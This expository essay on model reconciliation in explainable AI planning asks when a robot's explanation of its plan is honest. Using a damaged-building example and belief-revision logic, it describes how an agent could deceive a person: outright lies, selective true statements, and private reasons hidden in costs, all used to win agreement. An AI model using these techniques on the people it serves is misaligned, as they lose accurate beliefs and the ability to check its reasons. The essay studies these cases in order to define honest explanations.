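# Honest Explanation and Belief Engineering in Model Reconciliation

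## How an agent explains a plan by editing a person's model of the task

Model reconciliation is a method from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. It applies when an agent, such as a robot, chooses a plan that looks wrong to the person watching, usually because their models of the task differ. The person may have an out-of-date map, or may not know that the robot topples over if it drives with its arm out. The robot compares its own model with its estimate of the person's and tells the person about some of the differences. If it chooses the right ones, the plan then looks to the person like the best one available.

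The method goes back to *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues. They objected to planners that justify a decision purely in terms of their own model. They called this a soliloquy, helpful to an expert debugging the machine but to hardly anyone else. Planning researchers have continued to work on the problem, and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still describes it as a recurring theme.

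A machine that can work out which beliefs to change so that a person accepts a plan can do so even when the person should not accept it. In the preface to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) warn that the ability to manipulate mental models also lets AI agents lie and deceive. Distinguishing an honest edit from a manipulative one is harder than it looks, because the formal test of a finished explanation is whether the person agrees.

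### Planning tasks, and a damaged building

A *model* of a planning task consists of facts, actions, a start and a goal. A fact, such as "the robot is in room 1", either holds or doesn't hold in a given situation. The planner describes a situation by listing the facts that hold in it, so any fact missing from the list counts as false. An action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the agent can take it), effects (facts that it makes true or false) and a cost. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. If an action's preconditions don't hold when the agent reaches it, the whole sequence gets an infinite cost by convention. The optimal plan is the one with the lowest cost.

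Now take a damaged building that a robot has to cross, with a person following along on a screen. (This is a cut-down relative of the search-and-rescue scenes that planning researchers like to use, in which rubble closes some corridors and fallen walls open others.) Four routes lead across. North costs 2, middle 4, east 5 and south 6, and for simplicity each route counts as a single action. North and middle both lie behind a door on the left. Five facts matter:

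1. The left door works.
2. The north route is blocked.
3. The middle route is blocked.
4. A wall has collapsed and opened the east route.
5. The east route is blocked further on.

The south route is always open. The person has the old floor plan and believes only fact 1. By the planner's convention, the other four facts are false in the person's model, so it has no blockages and an intact wall where the east route would begin. The person therefore expects the robot to go north, at a cost of 2.

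In version A of the example, all five facts are true. Rubble soon blocks the way east, the north and middle routes are no use, and going south is the lowest-cost plan that works, so the robot goes south. To the person, this plan seems to have three times the necessary cost.

### The model reconciliation problem

Let R (for robot) be the agent's model, which consists of the actions, costs, starting facts and goal it uses to plan. Let H be the human's model, which is the agent's representation of what the person believes about the same task. For a plan π and a model M, let C(π, M) be the cost of π in M and C\*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in M.

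Chakraborti and colleagues define a model reconciliation problem as R, H and a plan π that is optimal in R, so that C(π, R) = C\*(R). The plan needs an explanation when it is worse than optimal in H, so that C(π, H) > C\*(H). In the building example, C(π, H) is 6 and C\*(H) is 2.

The robot could do what the person expects, and there is a separate line of research on such plans. That wouldn't help in the building, where the expected route is full of rubble. The robot can instead keep its plan and change H.

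H is always an estimate. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) remark in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that there is "no PDDL inside the human's head". PDDL is the standard language for writing planning tasks. H is a copy of the agent's own planning problem, altered to match what the agent thinks the person believes.

Chakraborti and colleagues break a model up into a list of small statements, each specifying a fact in the starting state or goal, or a precondition, effect or cost of an action. An edit to H either adds one statement that R contains or removes one that R lacks, so every edit brings H one step closer to R. (They concede in their conclusion that without this rule, the planner could offer explanations that are false according to its own model.) A set of edits E turns the human's model into a new one, H + E.

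They count E as an explanation of some sort if it narrows the gap between the cost of the plan and the cost of the best plan the person can see. A *complete* explanation closes the gap:

C(π, H + E) = C\*(H + E)

In the building example, the gap starts at 6 − 2 = 4. When the agent tells the person that north is blocked, the best route in the person's model becomes the middle one, and the gap falls to 6 − 4 = 2. When the agent adds that the middle is also blocked, no route in the person's model is better than south, so the gap is zero and the explanation is complete.

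The *minimal* explanation, which the papers call a minimally complete explanation (MCE), is the smallest complete one. The algorithm finds it by searching through models much as a planner searches through situations. It starts from H, tries sets of edits from smallest to largest, finds the optimal plan in each resulting model, and stops at the first model in which π is optimal. In version A the two models differ on four facts, which makes sixteen possible models between H and R. No single edit is enough, and only one of the six possible pairs works, so the minimal explanation is "north and middle are blocked".

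At the other extreme, the agent can give the person the full list of differences, which in version A means all four facts. The full list is always a complete explanation, because it turns H into R, and π is optimal in R. The agent can produce it without searching, but its drawback is length.

How much a minimal explanation leaves out varies a lot with the task. Chakraborti and colleagues deleted parts of the action descriptions in three standard test domains to simulate a person's ignorance, and then computed explanations. When the agent's and the person's models differed in ten places, two or three edits were enough in a block-stacking domain, and one or two in a planetary-rover domain. In a logistics domain with five differences, the minimal explanation needed four or all five. Finding a minimal explanation can be slow. For one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds when the models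 differed in three places and nearly two hours when they differed in ten.

The method covers beliefs about actions as well as places. The running example in the 2017 paper is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. The person's model of Fetch lacks three facts: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The person therefore wonders why Fetch tucks its arm before carrying a block across the room. The minimal explanation is only that driving requires a tucked arm. This makes the plan look fine to the person, even though they still have the wrong idea about the torso.

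Is that a defect? Sreedharan and colleagues think it is how people explain things anyway. Doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors, and schools teach Newton before Einstein. For search and rescue there is a more practical reason, which Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, spell out: the commander outside the building is running a whole operation, and a report of every change to the map would swamp them. These are good reasons for brevity. They also mean that a minimal explanation leaves a false belief in place whenever agreement does not depend on correcting it. (Agreement of this sort can come undone when the person learns something else, which is why the same researchers also define a *monotonic* explanation, one that stays complete whatever further true edits follow.)

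The method makes strong assumptions. The person must plan as well as the planner, or H + E would not show what they will conclude, and the agent must know H. Sreedharan and colleagues relax the second requirement by letting the agent work with a set of candidate models and look for one explanation that is complete in all of them, but the set doubles in size with every belief the agent is unsure about. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that people who need a robot's help at home will not write out their beliefs for it. In the system it describes, a language model guesses the relevant differences from the person's question, without an explicit H.

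*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) points out a further complication, which matters more for honesty. A task can have several minimal explanations of the same size, and people value them differently even though the formalism ranks them equally. What the person hears then depends on somebody's choice or on a tie-breaking rule in the code.

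The definition uses R in two ways, as the source of permissible edits and as the model in which the plan must already be optimal. Completeness, which determines whether the explanation has done its job, depends only on H + E. The definition does not refer to the world itself. Sreedharan and colleagues state explicitly that "the robot model need not be the ground truth", since a robot can only explain what it believes, and its beliefs may be wrong.

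### What a person does with a new fact

Treating an explanation as an edit assumes, for simplicity, that a listener who is told north is blocked will believe it and change nothing else in their picture of the building. Whether a reasonable person should respond this way is a question for *belief revision*, the formal study of how beliefs should change when new information arrives.

The standard theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who introduced it in a 1985 paper. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, still rate it the most influential normative theory in the field. AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences K that contains all its logical consequences. Nobody believes every consequence of what they believe, so the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed reading K as what the person is committed to believing.

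K can change in three ways. *Expansion* adds a sentence p, along with whatever now follows, and removes nothing. *Contraction* removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest. *Revision* adds p and gives up whatever has to go to keep the result consistent. Levi's formula builds revision out of the other two. To revise by p, contract by the negation of p and then expand by p:

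K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The person with the floor plan believes that north is clear, so learning that it is blocked requires revision. If they had held no view about north, expansion would have been enough.

Six basic postulates then say what a rational revision looks like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives them in this form, here put into words:

- *Closure*: the new set of beliefs contains all of its own consequences.
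- *Success*: the new set contains p.
- *Inclusion*: the new set contains nothing beyond what the old beliefs and p jointly imply.
- *Vacuity*: if p contradicts nothing in K, revising by p is the same as expanding by p.
- *Consistency*: the new set is consistent, as long as p is.
- *Extensionality*: logically equivalent pieces of information produce the same result.

Two supplementary postulates cover compound information. Together they require that revising by "p and q" gives the same beliefs as revising by p and then adding q, if q is compatible with the beliefs held after learning p.

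Success is the most disputed postulate. It requires that new information always be accepted, whoever supplied it and however odd it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a sensible person may find some statements too implausible ever to believe. Model reconciliation assumes Success, since every edit the agent communicates takes effect in the person's model.

The principle of *minimal change* underlies several of the other postulates. As Cevolani and Calandra word it in *Approaching the Truth via Belief Change in Propositional Languages*, a person should keep as many old beliefs as possible and take on as few new ones as possible. This is mostly sensible, but there are awkward cases. Lin, in *Belief Revision Theory*, discusses a woman who believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. She learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, so she gives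 up her beliefs about those two (both might be Italian, both might be French) and keeps the one about Satie. Then she learns that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. That contradicts nothing she now believes, so by Vacuity she should drop nothing. But all three composers now share a country, she doesn't know which, and it seems reasonable for her to stop believing that Satie is French. Lin presents this as an apparent counterexample that defenders of AGM may yet explain away. The person in the building example keeps the belief about the wall because nobody has contradicted it, which is the same reason Vacuity gives for the woman to keep her belief about Satie.

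There is a more visual way to put all this, in terms of possible worlds. Five facts, each true or false, give thirty-two ways the building could be. Suppose that the person ranks these worlds from most to least plausible and believes whatever holds in the most plausible ones. Lin describes revision by a new piece of information as a procedure in three steps:

1. Rule out every world in which the information is false.
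2. Among the worlds that are left, find the most plausible and rule out the others.
3. Believe whatever is true in all the worlds that remain.

For the person with the floor plan, the most plausible world is the one where the door works and nothing else has happened. Suppose other worlds are less plausible the more of its facts they change. When the person hears that north and middle are blocked, they rule out twenty-four worlds and keep eight. The most plausible of the eight is H + E, which changes only those two facts and leaves the wall standing.

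Counting edits therefore amounts to one particular ranking of worlds, and other rankings are possible. Someone who has been inside earthquake-damaged buildings might think that two blocked corridors and an intact wall are an unlikely combination. After hearing the same two sentences, that person would believe that the wall is down, see a way east at a cost of 5, and ask why the robot is taking a route that costs 6. Both people satisfy every AGM postulate. In 1988 Adam Grove proved that a way of revising beliefs satisfies the postulates, including the supplementary ones, if and only if it is produced by a ranking in which any two worlds are comparable and, for every consistent piece of information, some worlds rank highest among those compatible with it. The postulates therefore require a ranking but don't determine which one.

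They also leave out truth by design. Cevolani and Calandra quote Gärdenfors's 1988 book, in which he calls truth and falsity "irrelevant for the analysis of belief systems" because truth concerns how beliefs relate to the external world, whereas he was studying how beliefs change. He expected traditional philosophers to find this heretical, and wanted to show how far one could get without the notion, which turned out to be a long way. Cevolani and Calandra note that Hans Rott, who did much to develop AGM, later argued that truth should matter more in the theory. Lin compares AGM with a rival tradition, formal learning theory, which judges a way of forming beliefs by whether it gets to the right answer. Suppose someone wonders whether all ravens are black and only ever believes what the observations so far strictly imply. If all ravens are black, this person will never come to believe it,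 and learning theorists count that as a failure, however cautious and consistent the person has been.

The person in the building has heard two true sentences and revised their beliefs without a logical error, but still believes that a collapsed wall is standing.

### When the east route is clear

In version A, that leftover mistake does no harm. The person thinks the east route is closed because of a wall rather than a blockage further on, but south is the best route in either case.

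The only change in Version B is that the east route is clear all the way, so fact 5 is false and the other four are still true. The best plan is now to go east, at a cost of 5. The robot knows this but prefers to go south for its own reasons. When the person asks why, it again says that the north and middle routes are blocked.

| Route | Cost | In the person's model at first | In the person's model after the explanation | In fact, version A | In fact, version B |
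|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | open | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Middle | 4 | open | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| East | 5 | closed by a wall | closed by a wall | blocked further on | open |
| South | 6 | open | open | open | open |
| Best route | | north | south | south | east |

The explanation passes the completeness test in both versions because the test uses only the column for the person's model after the explanation, and that column is the same in both. AGM theory doesn't distinguish the versions either, because in both the person starts with the same beliefs, receives the same information and revises in the same way.

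Version B is not a model reconciliation problem, because the definition starts from a plan that is optimal in R, and south is not. But this condition gives the person very little protection. They cannot inspect R, so they cannot tell a robot that meets the condition from one that ignores it. The condition is also easy to meet on paper. Suppose the robot's designers write its private reasons into its costs, so that south costs 4.5 in R and east still costs 5. South is then optimal in R, the problem is well formed, and "north and middle are blocked" is still the minimal explanation, so the robot never tells the person about the cost of 4.5.

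Most people would say that something has gone wrong in version B, even though the robot has said nothing false and the person has reasoned properly from what they heard. The problem must be outside H + E, because that model is the same in both versions. It may be in the robot's own model, in the fact about the wall that the robot withheld, or in why the robot picked those two sentences.

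## The view that every statement must be true of the agent's own model

On the most obvious view, an explanation is honest if the agent believes what it says. Model reconciliation has had this rule from the start. Chakraborti and colleagues require every edit to be "consistent with the model of the planner". The robot in version B follows the rule and still misleads, so honesty must require something more. The rule still excludes a great deal, which becomes clear when an agent is free to ignore it.

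### Checking an edit

Treat R and H as sets of small statements. An explanation E adds some statements to H (call these E⁺) and removes others (E⁻). Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, give the rule in its cleanest form:

E⁺ ⊆ R ∖ H and E⁻ ⊆ H ∖ R

R ∖ H contains what is in R but not in H, and H ∖ R contains what is in H but not in R. The person ends up with H + E = (H ∖ E⁻) ∪ E⁺.

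In version A, R contains all five facts and H contains only the first, that the left door works. The robot may tell the person any of the other four. It may not remove anything from H, because every fact in H is also in R. "The left door is blocked" fails the check because it would remove fact 1, which is in R, from H.

Anyone who can see R can carry out this check by looking up each statement, without doing any planning. Checking that an explanation is complete is much harder, because the auditor has to show that no cheaper plan exists in H + E. Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati prove that deciding whether a complete explanation of a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above NP. The difficulty has two layers, because there must be a set of edits and every cheaper plan must fail under those edits. Both layers concern agreement, and requiring the statements to be true doesn't add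 another.

The rule has two other advantages. First, the agent can only guess at the person's model, and a wrong guess can leave an explanation incomplete, but it can't turn a statement from R into a lie. At worst, the person hears something they already knew. Second, each edit that passes the check removes exactly one difference between the models, so an agent that keeps explaining never has to take anything back, and the person eventually ends up with R.

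The same rule applies when actions have uncertain results. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) defines explanation as copying chosen numbers from the agent's model into the person's. In its example, a warehouse robot has a 0.25 chance of slipping on some squares of the floor. The robot can tell a new employee this probability or omit it, but the formalism cannot express a false one.

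### Lies of omission and commission

In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati removed this rule to see what explanations the same method would produce. In their example, a robot inside a damaged building has to photograph a swimming pool for Dave, its supervisor outside. It plans a route through the pump and fan room, and Dave asks why it isn't taking one of the direct paths from the engine room. The honest minimal explanation is that there is rubble in two places. But the robot could also say that the map is wrong and there is no door between it and the pool, that rubble has blocked the door, or that there is a Wumpus (a monster from an early computer game) in the area. Each of these takes one edit to Dave's model instead of two, and each leaves him unable to think of a better route.

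The building example works the same way. North and middle both lie behind the left door, so the false statement "the left door is blocked" rules out both with one edit, while a true explanation needs two.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati use *lie of omission* to mean denying something that is in R, whereas in ordinary English it means keeping quiet about something. Formally, the agent runs model reconciliation with an empty model in place of R, so that every edit removes one of the person's beliefs. For example, someone who believes none of the five facts thinks that the left door doesn't work and the wall is standing, so south is the only way across and the robot's plan already looks best. If they then learn that the door works, they have the same model as the person with the floor plan, and the plan looks bad. The robot can make its plan look best again either by adding two true facts about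 blockages or by denying that the door works. Such a denial isn't always an option, because removing true beliefs doesn't always make a plan look better.

A *lie of commission* adds something that isn't in R. With such lies, the agent can aim for any model that the statements in R and H allow. The Wumpus falls outside even that range, because it isn't in the vocabulary of either model. To invent such things, Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggest borrowing a technique from story-writing programs, which use a database of related words to come up with plausible new actions. Sreedharan and colleagues add in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that a large language model could do this.

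Whether a lie counts as omission or commission may depend only on how the model is written, as Chakraborti and Kambhampati note. If the model expresses the door's state with the fact "the left door works", the lie about the door removes a statement and counts as omission. If it uses the fact "the left door is blocked" instead, the same lie adds a statement and counts as commission. The check on R catches the lie in both cases.

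They then ask why the plan should be optimal in R at all if the aim is only to persuade. Their *persuasion process* takes H and a plan π and returns any model in which π is optimal. The edits no longer have to come from R, and the plan no longer has to be optimal in R, so only the completeness test remains. This is the plainest form of belief engineering, in which the agent edits a person's beliefs to secure agreement, whether or not the agreement is warranted.

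### Is the truth easier to compute?

Chakraborti and Kambhampati do give one argument for honesty. If R and H differ in d statements, a truthful agent has 2^d models to consider. An agent that is free to lie has no target model to guide its search and may have to consider as many as 2^(r + h), where r and h are the numbers of statements in R and H. If two models have a hundred statements each and differ in ten places, the truthful agent has about a thousand models to consider and the liar has up to about 10^60. They conclude that it is "always much easier to tell the truth", for people as well as machines. They quote the narrator of Mark Haddon's novel *The Curious Incident of the Dog in the Night-Time*, who says that only one thing happened at a particular time and place, while infinitely many things didn't.

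Allowing lies gives the agent a larger space of models, which takes longer to search in full, but it can still shorten the search. The agent stops at the first model that works, and the larger space may contain one much closer to the start. In the building, the truthful robot has to reject H and all four single edits before it tries any pairs, so it tests between six and eleven models. A robot that can also lie about the door has five single edits to try, and one of them works, so it tests at most six models. Lies of omission take even less computation. The person has only one belief on the list to remove, which leaves two models to test, and Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe these lies as the easiest to compute.

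An agent that is free to lie can still say anything true, so its shortest explanation is never longer than the shortest honest one and is sometimes shorter. If designers ask for brevity without requiring honesty, the agent will lie whenever a lie is shorter than every honest explanation. The computation needed to find lies won't reliably prevent this, so designers have to require honesty explicitly.

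### Why the listener can't do the checking

Perhaps the person would notice the lie. Van Ditmarsch's *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* gives a logic for working this out. It represents beliefs using possible worlds joined by arrows. An arrow from world s to world t means that a person in s considers t possible. The person believes whatever is true in every world reached by an arrow from the actual world. When a trusting person hears φ, every arrow to a world where φ is false disappears, whether or not φ is true in the actual world.

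Announcements then come in two kinds. A truthful announcement, !φ, can take place only where φ is true, and a lying one, ¡φ, only where φ is false. (The speaker in this simple version is an outside observer who knows all the facts, so being truthful and being right amount to the same thing.) Read B as "the person believes" and [!φ] as "after the truthful announcement of φ". The laws for what the person believes afterwards are:

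[!φ]Bψ ↔ (φ → B[!φ]ψ)

[¡φ]Bψ ↔ (¬φ → B[!φ]ψ)

The two lines have different conditions, φ and ¬φ, but the same resulting belief, B[!φ]ψ. A person who is lied to therefore ends up with the same beliefs as if the statement had been true. Suppose someone doesn't know whether the left door works, and the robot says it is blocked. They will believe the robot and be satisfied with the southern route whether or not the door is blocked.

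Distrust doesn't help much either. Van Ditmarsch also models a sceptic, who rejects whatever contradicts their present beliefs, and a listener who revises those beliefs to accept what they are told, as the Success postulate requires. The person with the floor plan believes that the door works and that the north and middle routes are clear. A sceptic would reject both the lie about the door and the truth about the rubble, while a listener who revises would accept both. The listener therefore can't apply the rule, and someone with access to R, such as the manufacturer or an inspector, has to do it.

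Van Ditmarsch uses the word *bluffing* for asserting something while being unsure of it. The planning models used here cannot record such doubt. A robot that has caught a single glimpse of what might be rubble must either put "north is blocked" into its model R or leave it out. If the robot puts it in, it can announce the blockage with unfounded confidence, and the inspector will find nothing wrong.

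*True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2018) describes statements that are false until somebody believes them. "The door is blocked, or you believe that it is" is false if the door works and the listener has no belief either way. A listener who accepts the statement will conclude that the door is blocked, which makes the second half true. Model reconciliation avoids this problem because its edits describe the task and never the person's own beliefs.

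### When the agent is mistaken

The rule checks statements against R, which may be wrong. If the robot has mistaken a cloud of dust for rubble, "north is blocked" passes the check but makes the person's model less accurate. Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, rule this out by assuming that the agent's model is correct and complete and that only the person's can contain errors. As they argue, this is reasonable from the perspective of the agent giving the explanation, but the person has a different perspective.

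A defender of the rule can answer that nobody can do better than say what they believe. In van Ditmarsch's terms, an announcement is truthful if the speaker believes it, even when it is false. And if the agent states its mistaken belief openly, somebody can correct it. In *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan and colleagues mention a wider dialogue in which the agent finds out that it is wrong and updates its model.

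The robot in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments, relies on this. A user asks why it can't grasp the greenish cup. The robot searches its models, finds that it hasn't located a green mug, and tells the user so. The user replies that there is one on the counter. The robot can then suggest moving the wheelchair to give the camera a better view, and if that doesn't work, it adds the mug to its model based on what the user said. If the disagreement is over the state of something, such as whether the microwave is open, the robot overwrites its belief directly.

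This works only because the explanation is true of R. If the robot had given a more convenient excuse, such as a low battery, the user would have argued about the battery, and the robot still wouldn't know about the mug. This is probably the best argument for the rule, because it shows why the agent's real beliefs are useful to the person even when those beliefs are false.

The researchers ran the system three times on each of 40 episodes. Its explanations were always right when the problem was an object the robot hadn't located, and right 79 percent of the time when it was an unmet precondition. A model that saw the same pictures but had no access to the robot's models did considerably worse. Most of the mistakes about preconditions seemed to come from odd names in the robot's database, such as a kitchen cabinet listed under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes took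 for an IKEA bag. Adding a short glossary raised accuracy on preconditions to 92 percent. Chakraborti and Kambhampati say that somebody has to explicitly program an agent to lie, but an agent that uses a language model to put R into words can break the rule by accident, as happened in about a fifth of the precondition explanations before the glossary was added.

Correction also works for plans. Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, a planning assistant for a firefighting commander. RADAR explains an unexpected step in its plan by saying that the fire chief needs one alert before big engines go out and another before rescuers do. The commander agrees about the rescuers but not about the engines, so RADAR changes its own model and plans again.

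Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, don't assume that either the robot or the person starts with a correct model. In their proposal, the two exchange missing facts until each can predict closely enough what the other will do. But this is another test of agreement, and two partners who share a false belief would pass it. Their planned experiment, about hosting a dinner party, couldn't reveal this problem because both partners start with correct but incomplete information.

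How well correction protects a person depends on what that person can see. The user in the wheelchair can check the counter by looking at it. The person outside the damaged building sent in a robot because they had only an old floor plan, so they have no grounds to object if the robot mistakes dust for rubble.

### True, but not the reason

Suppose the robot goes south out of habit, without comparing the routes, and only afterwards notices that the north and middle routes are blocked. If it offers these facts as its explanation, both statements are true of R, but neither affected the decision. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that one could call such reconstructions lies, because the model they convey played no part in the agent's reasoning. The researchers themselves use the word only for statements that the agent knows to be false.

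Most people don't seem to mind a true explanation that differs from the explainer's own reasoning. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, a survey mainly about white lies, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) asked 147 people to imagine searching a building with a teammate after an earthquake. In one scenario, a complicated route puzzles the teammate. The participant could say that the left and right blocks have no connection in the upper part of the map. This is accurate and simpler than a list of rubble, but it isn't how the participant had worked out the route. When both teammates were human, only 15 percent objected, and more than half approved. Support was about 10 percentage points higher when a robot gave the explanation, and 20 points higher when a robot received it. However, the question came right after two about outright lies in the same situation, which may have made a true statement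 look better than it would have on its own.

A principled reason to side with the majority is that the explanation is supposed to show that the plan is the best one, and whether it is the best one in R doesn't depend on how the planner found it. That is enough for a commander who only has to approve the route, but one who has to predict the robot's behavior also needs to know how it chose the plan. If a crew clears the north route overnight, the commander will expect the robot to use it the next day, but a robot that goes south out of habit will still go south.

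An agent can even mislead someone about its reasons without making a statement. In another swimming pool scene, the robot takes the direct route that Dave expects and drives over the rubble because it wants to sit by the pool. Dave sees nothing odd and doesn't ask for an explanation, so there is no edit to check. Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe such decisions as "explicable for the wrong reasons".

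A stricter rule would let the agent cite a fact only if its plan would have been different without that fact. In version A, both of the robot's statements meet this standard, since the robot would have taken either route instead of the south one if it had been open. Fact 5, the blockage on the east route, also meets it, although the minimal explanation leaves it out. The rule would correctly stop a robot that goes south out of habit from citing these facts.

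But in version B, suppose the cost of south is rewritten in R as 4.5 to reflect the designers' private reasons. The robot would go north at a cost of 2 if north were open, and it would take the middle route at a cost of 4 if that were open. Both statements are true, and both blockages affected the choice, but the person still doesn't learn why the robot prefers south to east.

### Misleading with true statements

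Version B is therefore the hardest case for this view, with or without the stricter rule, because the check applies to each statement separately and both pass.

A defender could argue that the robot must be allowed to omit some things, since otherwise it would have to list every difference between its model and the human's. This is right, but the rule gives no way to tell acceptable omissions from unacceptable ones.

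Another reply is that silence can sometimes count as a statement. Van Ditmarsch holds, against some philosophers, that a person can lie without saying anything, by failing to act when a protocol everyone knows requires it. Suppose the person in the building knew that the robot always reports a newly opened route. Its silence about the collapsed wall would then count as a claim that the wall is standing, which is false of R, and the rule would forbid it. But in a minimal explanation the agent leaves out whatever isn't needed for agreement, so the person can't infer anything about the wall from its silence.

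Chakraborti and Kambhampati identify omissions in minimal explanations as the one form of deception in model reconciliation that nobody has to program on purpose. They also discuss a variant in which the agent questions the person to find gaps in their knowledge and uses those gaps to shorten the explanation. They call this "worrisome, though perfectly legitimate" by the usual standards for explanations.

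Augustine, whom van Ditmarsch quotes, described a liar as someone who has one thing in mind and says another, and said the fault lies in the desire to deceive. Checking statements against R catches a mismatch between mind and words, but not the desire to deceive, which may show only in which true statements the agent picks.

The difference between the versions may also show later, when the person learns more. Later in the day, Dave notices that a wall by the pool has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't come in that way. The robot tells him that this way is blocked too, and he is satisfied. The robot in version A could give the same answer about the east route. In version B the east route is clear, so if the person finds out about the wall, the robot can't truthfully make south look best again without revealing its private reasons.

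## The view that agreement must survive the rest of the truth

In version B, the person accepts the southern route only because they don't know that the wall has collapsed. If they find out, they will see a way east at a cost of 5 and stop agreeing. One way to rule out such cases is to require that the person would still agree after learning everything else the agent knows about the task.

Planning researchers call an explanation with this property *monotonic*. Chakraborti and colleagues introduced monotonicity in 2017 as one of four desirable properties of an explanation, along with completeness, brevity and ease of computation. In Sreedharan and colleagues' account, nothing the person later learns about the agent's model should make them doubt an earlier explanation. They compare this to a doctor who has to keep what a patient hears consistent throughout treatment. Both papers treat monotonicity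 as a useful feature rather than a test of honesty, but it handles version B better than checking each statement against R.

Let D be the full list of edits that would turn H into R. An explanation E, made up of edits from D, is monotonic if

C(π, H + E + F) = C\*(H + E + F) for every F ⊆ D ∖ E

Here F is whatever the person learns next. It can be empty, so every monotonic explanation is also complete. Any edits it contains must come from D, because almost any agreement would end if the person came to believe in a free tunnel that doesn't exist.

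The argument for this requirement is that if learning one more truth would end a person's agreement, that agreement depends on ignorance. An agent that knows such a truth and withholds it is relying on the person not to find out, whatever its motives. After a monotonic explanation, the person can learn the remaining facts in any order and from anyone, and will still agree at every step.

### How agreement comes undone

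Fetch, the wheeled robot from the 2017 paper, has to carry a block across a room. Suppose every action has a cost of 1. Fetch plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down, at a total cost of 4. The person expects the same plan without the tucking, at a cost of 3. The minimal explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm, which satisfies the person.

The person then reads in the manual that driving also requires a lowered torso. In their model, tucking the arm doesn't lower the torso, so Fetch would drive with its torso up and the plan can't work. They would add a separate action to lower the torso, which brings the cost to 5. Everything they have learned is true and has brought their model closer to R, yet the plan now looks impossible. It looks fine again once they learn that tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

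With three facts to learn, the person can be in eight positions:

| Driving requires a tucked arm | Driving requires a lowered torso | Tucking lowers the torso | Cost of Fetch's plan | Cost of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | 4 | 3 |
| known | – | – | 4 | 4 |
| – | known | – | fails | 4 |
| – | – | known | 4 | 3 |
| known | known | – | fails | 5 |
| known | – | known | 4 | 4 |
| – | known | known | 4 | 4 |
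| known | known | known | 4 | 4 |

The minimal explanation isn't monotonic, because adding one more fact leads from the second row to the fifth. Two pairs of facts are monotonic. Chakraborti and colleagues give the pair in the seventh row, which leaves out the requirement to tuck the arm and so doesn't contain the minimal explanation. The other pair, in the sixth row, works equally well, and an agent that has already given the minimal explanation can complete it by adding that tucking lowers the torso.

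In version A of the building example, hearing about the two blockages is enough for the person to agree with the robot's route. But if they then hear that the wall has collapsed, they will ask why the robot isn't going east. The smallest monotonic explanation has three edits: north is blocked, middle is blocked, and east is blocked further on. After hearing these, the person still believes the wall is standing, but learning otherwise would no longer change their mind about the route.

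Chakraborti and colleagues find such an explanation by searching backwards from R for the largest set of facts that the agent can leave out, provided that leaving out any part of the set is also harmless. In version A, the robot can leave out the wall. Leaving out any of the other three facts makes a better route appear, so no larger set that includes one of them can qualify, and the search ends after five models. The robot needs at least six to find the minimal explanation.

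An explanation can sometimes be made to last without making it longer. In the swimming pool scene, the robot tells Dave about rubble in two places, and the explanation fails later when he notices the collapsed wall. Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that the robot could have named a different pair of places, an equally short explanation that would have kept Dave satisfied after he saw the wall. An agent choosing between equally short explanations could therefore look for a monotonic one first.

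### Why version B has no monotonic explanation

A plan has a monotonic explanation made of true edits exactly when it is optimal in R. The proof takes a few lines:

- Suppose the plan is optimal in R. The agent can give the person the full list D, which turns H into R. The plan is optimal there and no edits remain, so the full list is a monotonic explanation.
- Suppose instead that E is a monotonic explanation. Let the person go on to learn all the remaining edits, so that their model becomes R. By the definition, the plan must still be optimal, so it is optimal in R.

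In version B, the wall is down in R and nothing blocks the way beyond it, so going east is better than going south. No set of true statements can therefore give the person a lasting reason to prefer south, and the robot can't both keep its plan and give a monotonic explanation.

Model reconciliation already requires a plan that is optimal in R, but the person can't check whether the robot has met that requirement. If everyone knows that the robot gives only monotonic explanations, its silence about the wall amounts to a claim that nothing else it knows would change the verdict. In version B that claim is false of R, so the robot has also broken the rule against false statements.

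Dave can also detect a broken promise of this kind. If the robot promised a monotonic explanation and the collapsed wall later surprises him, the robot either broke its promise or misjudged what he believed. After a minimal explanation, the same surprise is not evidence that anything went wrong.

The designers who hid their private reasons in a cost of 4.5 for south could satisfy the optimality requirement without telling the person that cost. A monotonic explanation has to include it, because otherwise the person would believe that south costs 6 and would switch to east on hearing about the wall. Once they know the cost, they can ask why a route that costs 6 on their floor plan costs the robot only 4.5, though they may not get a good answer.

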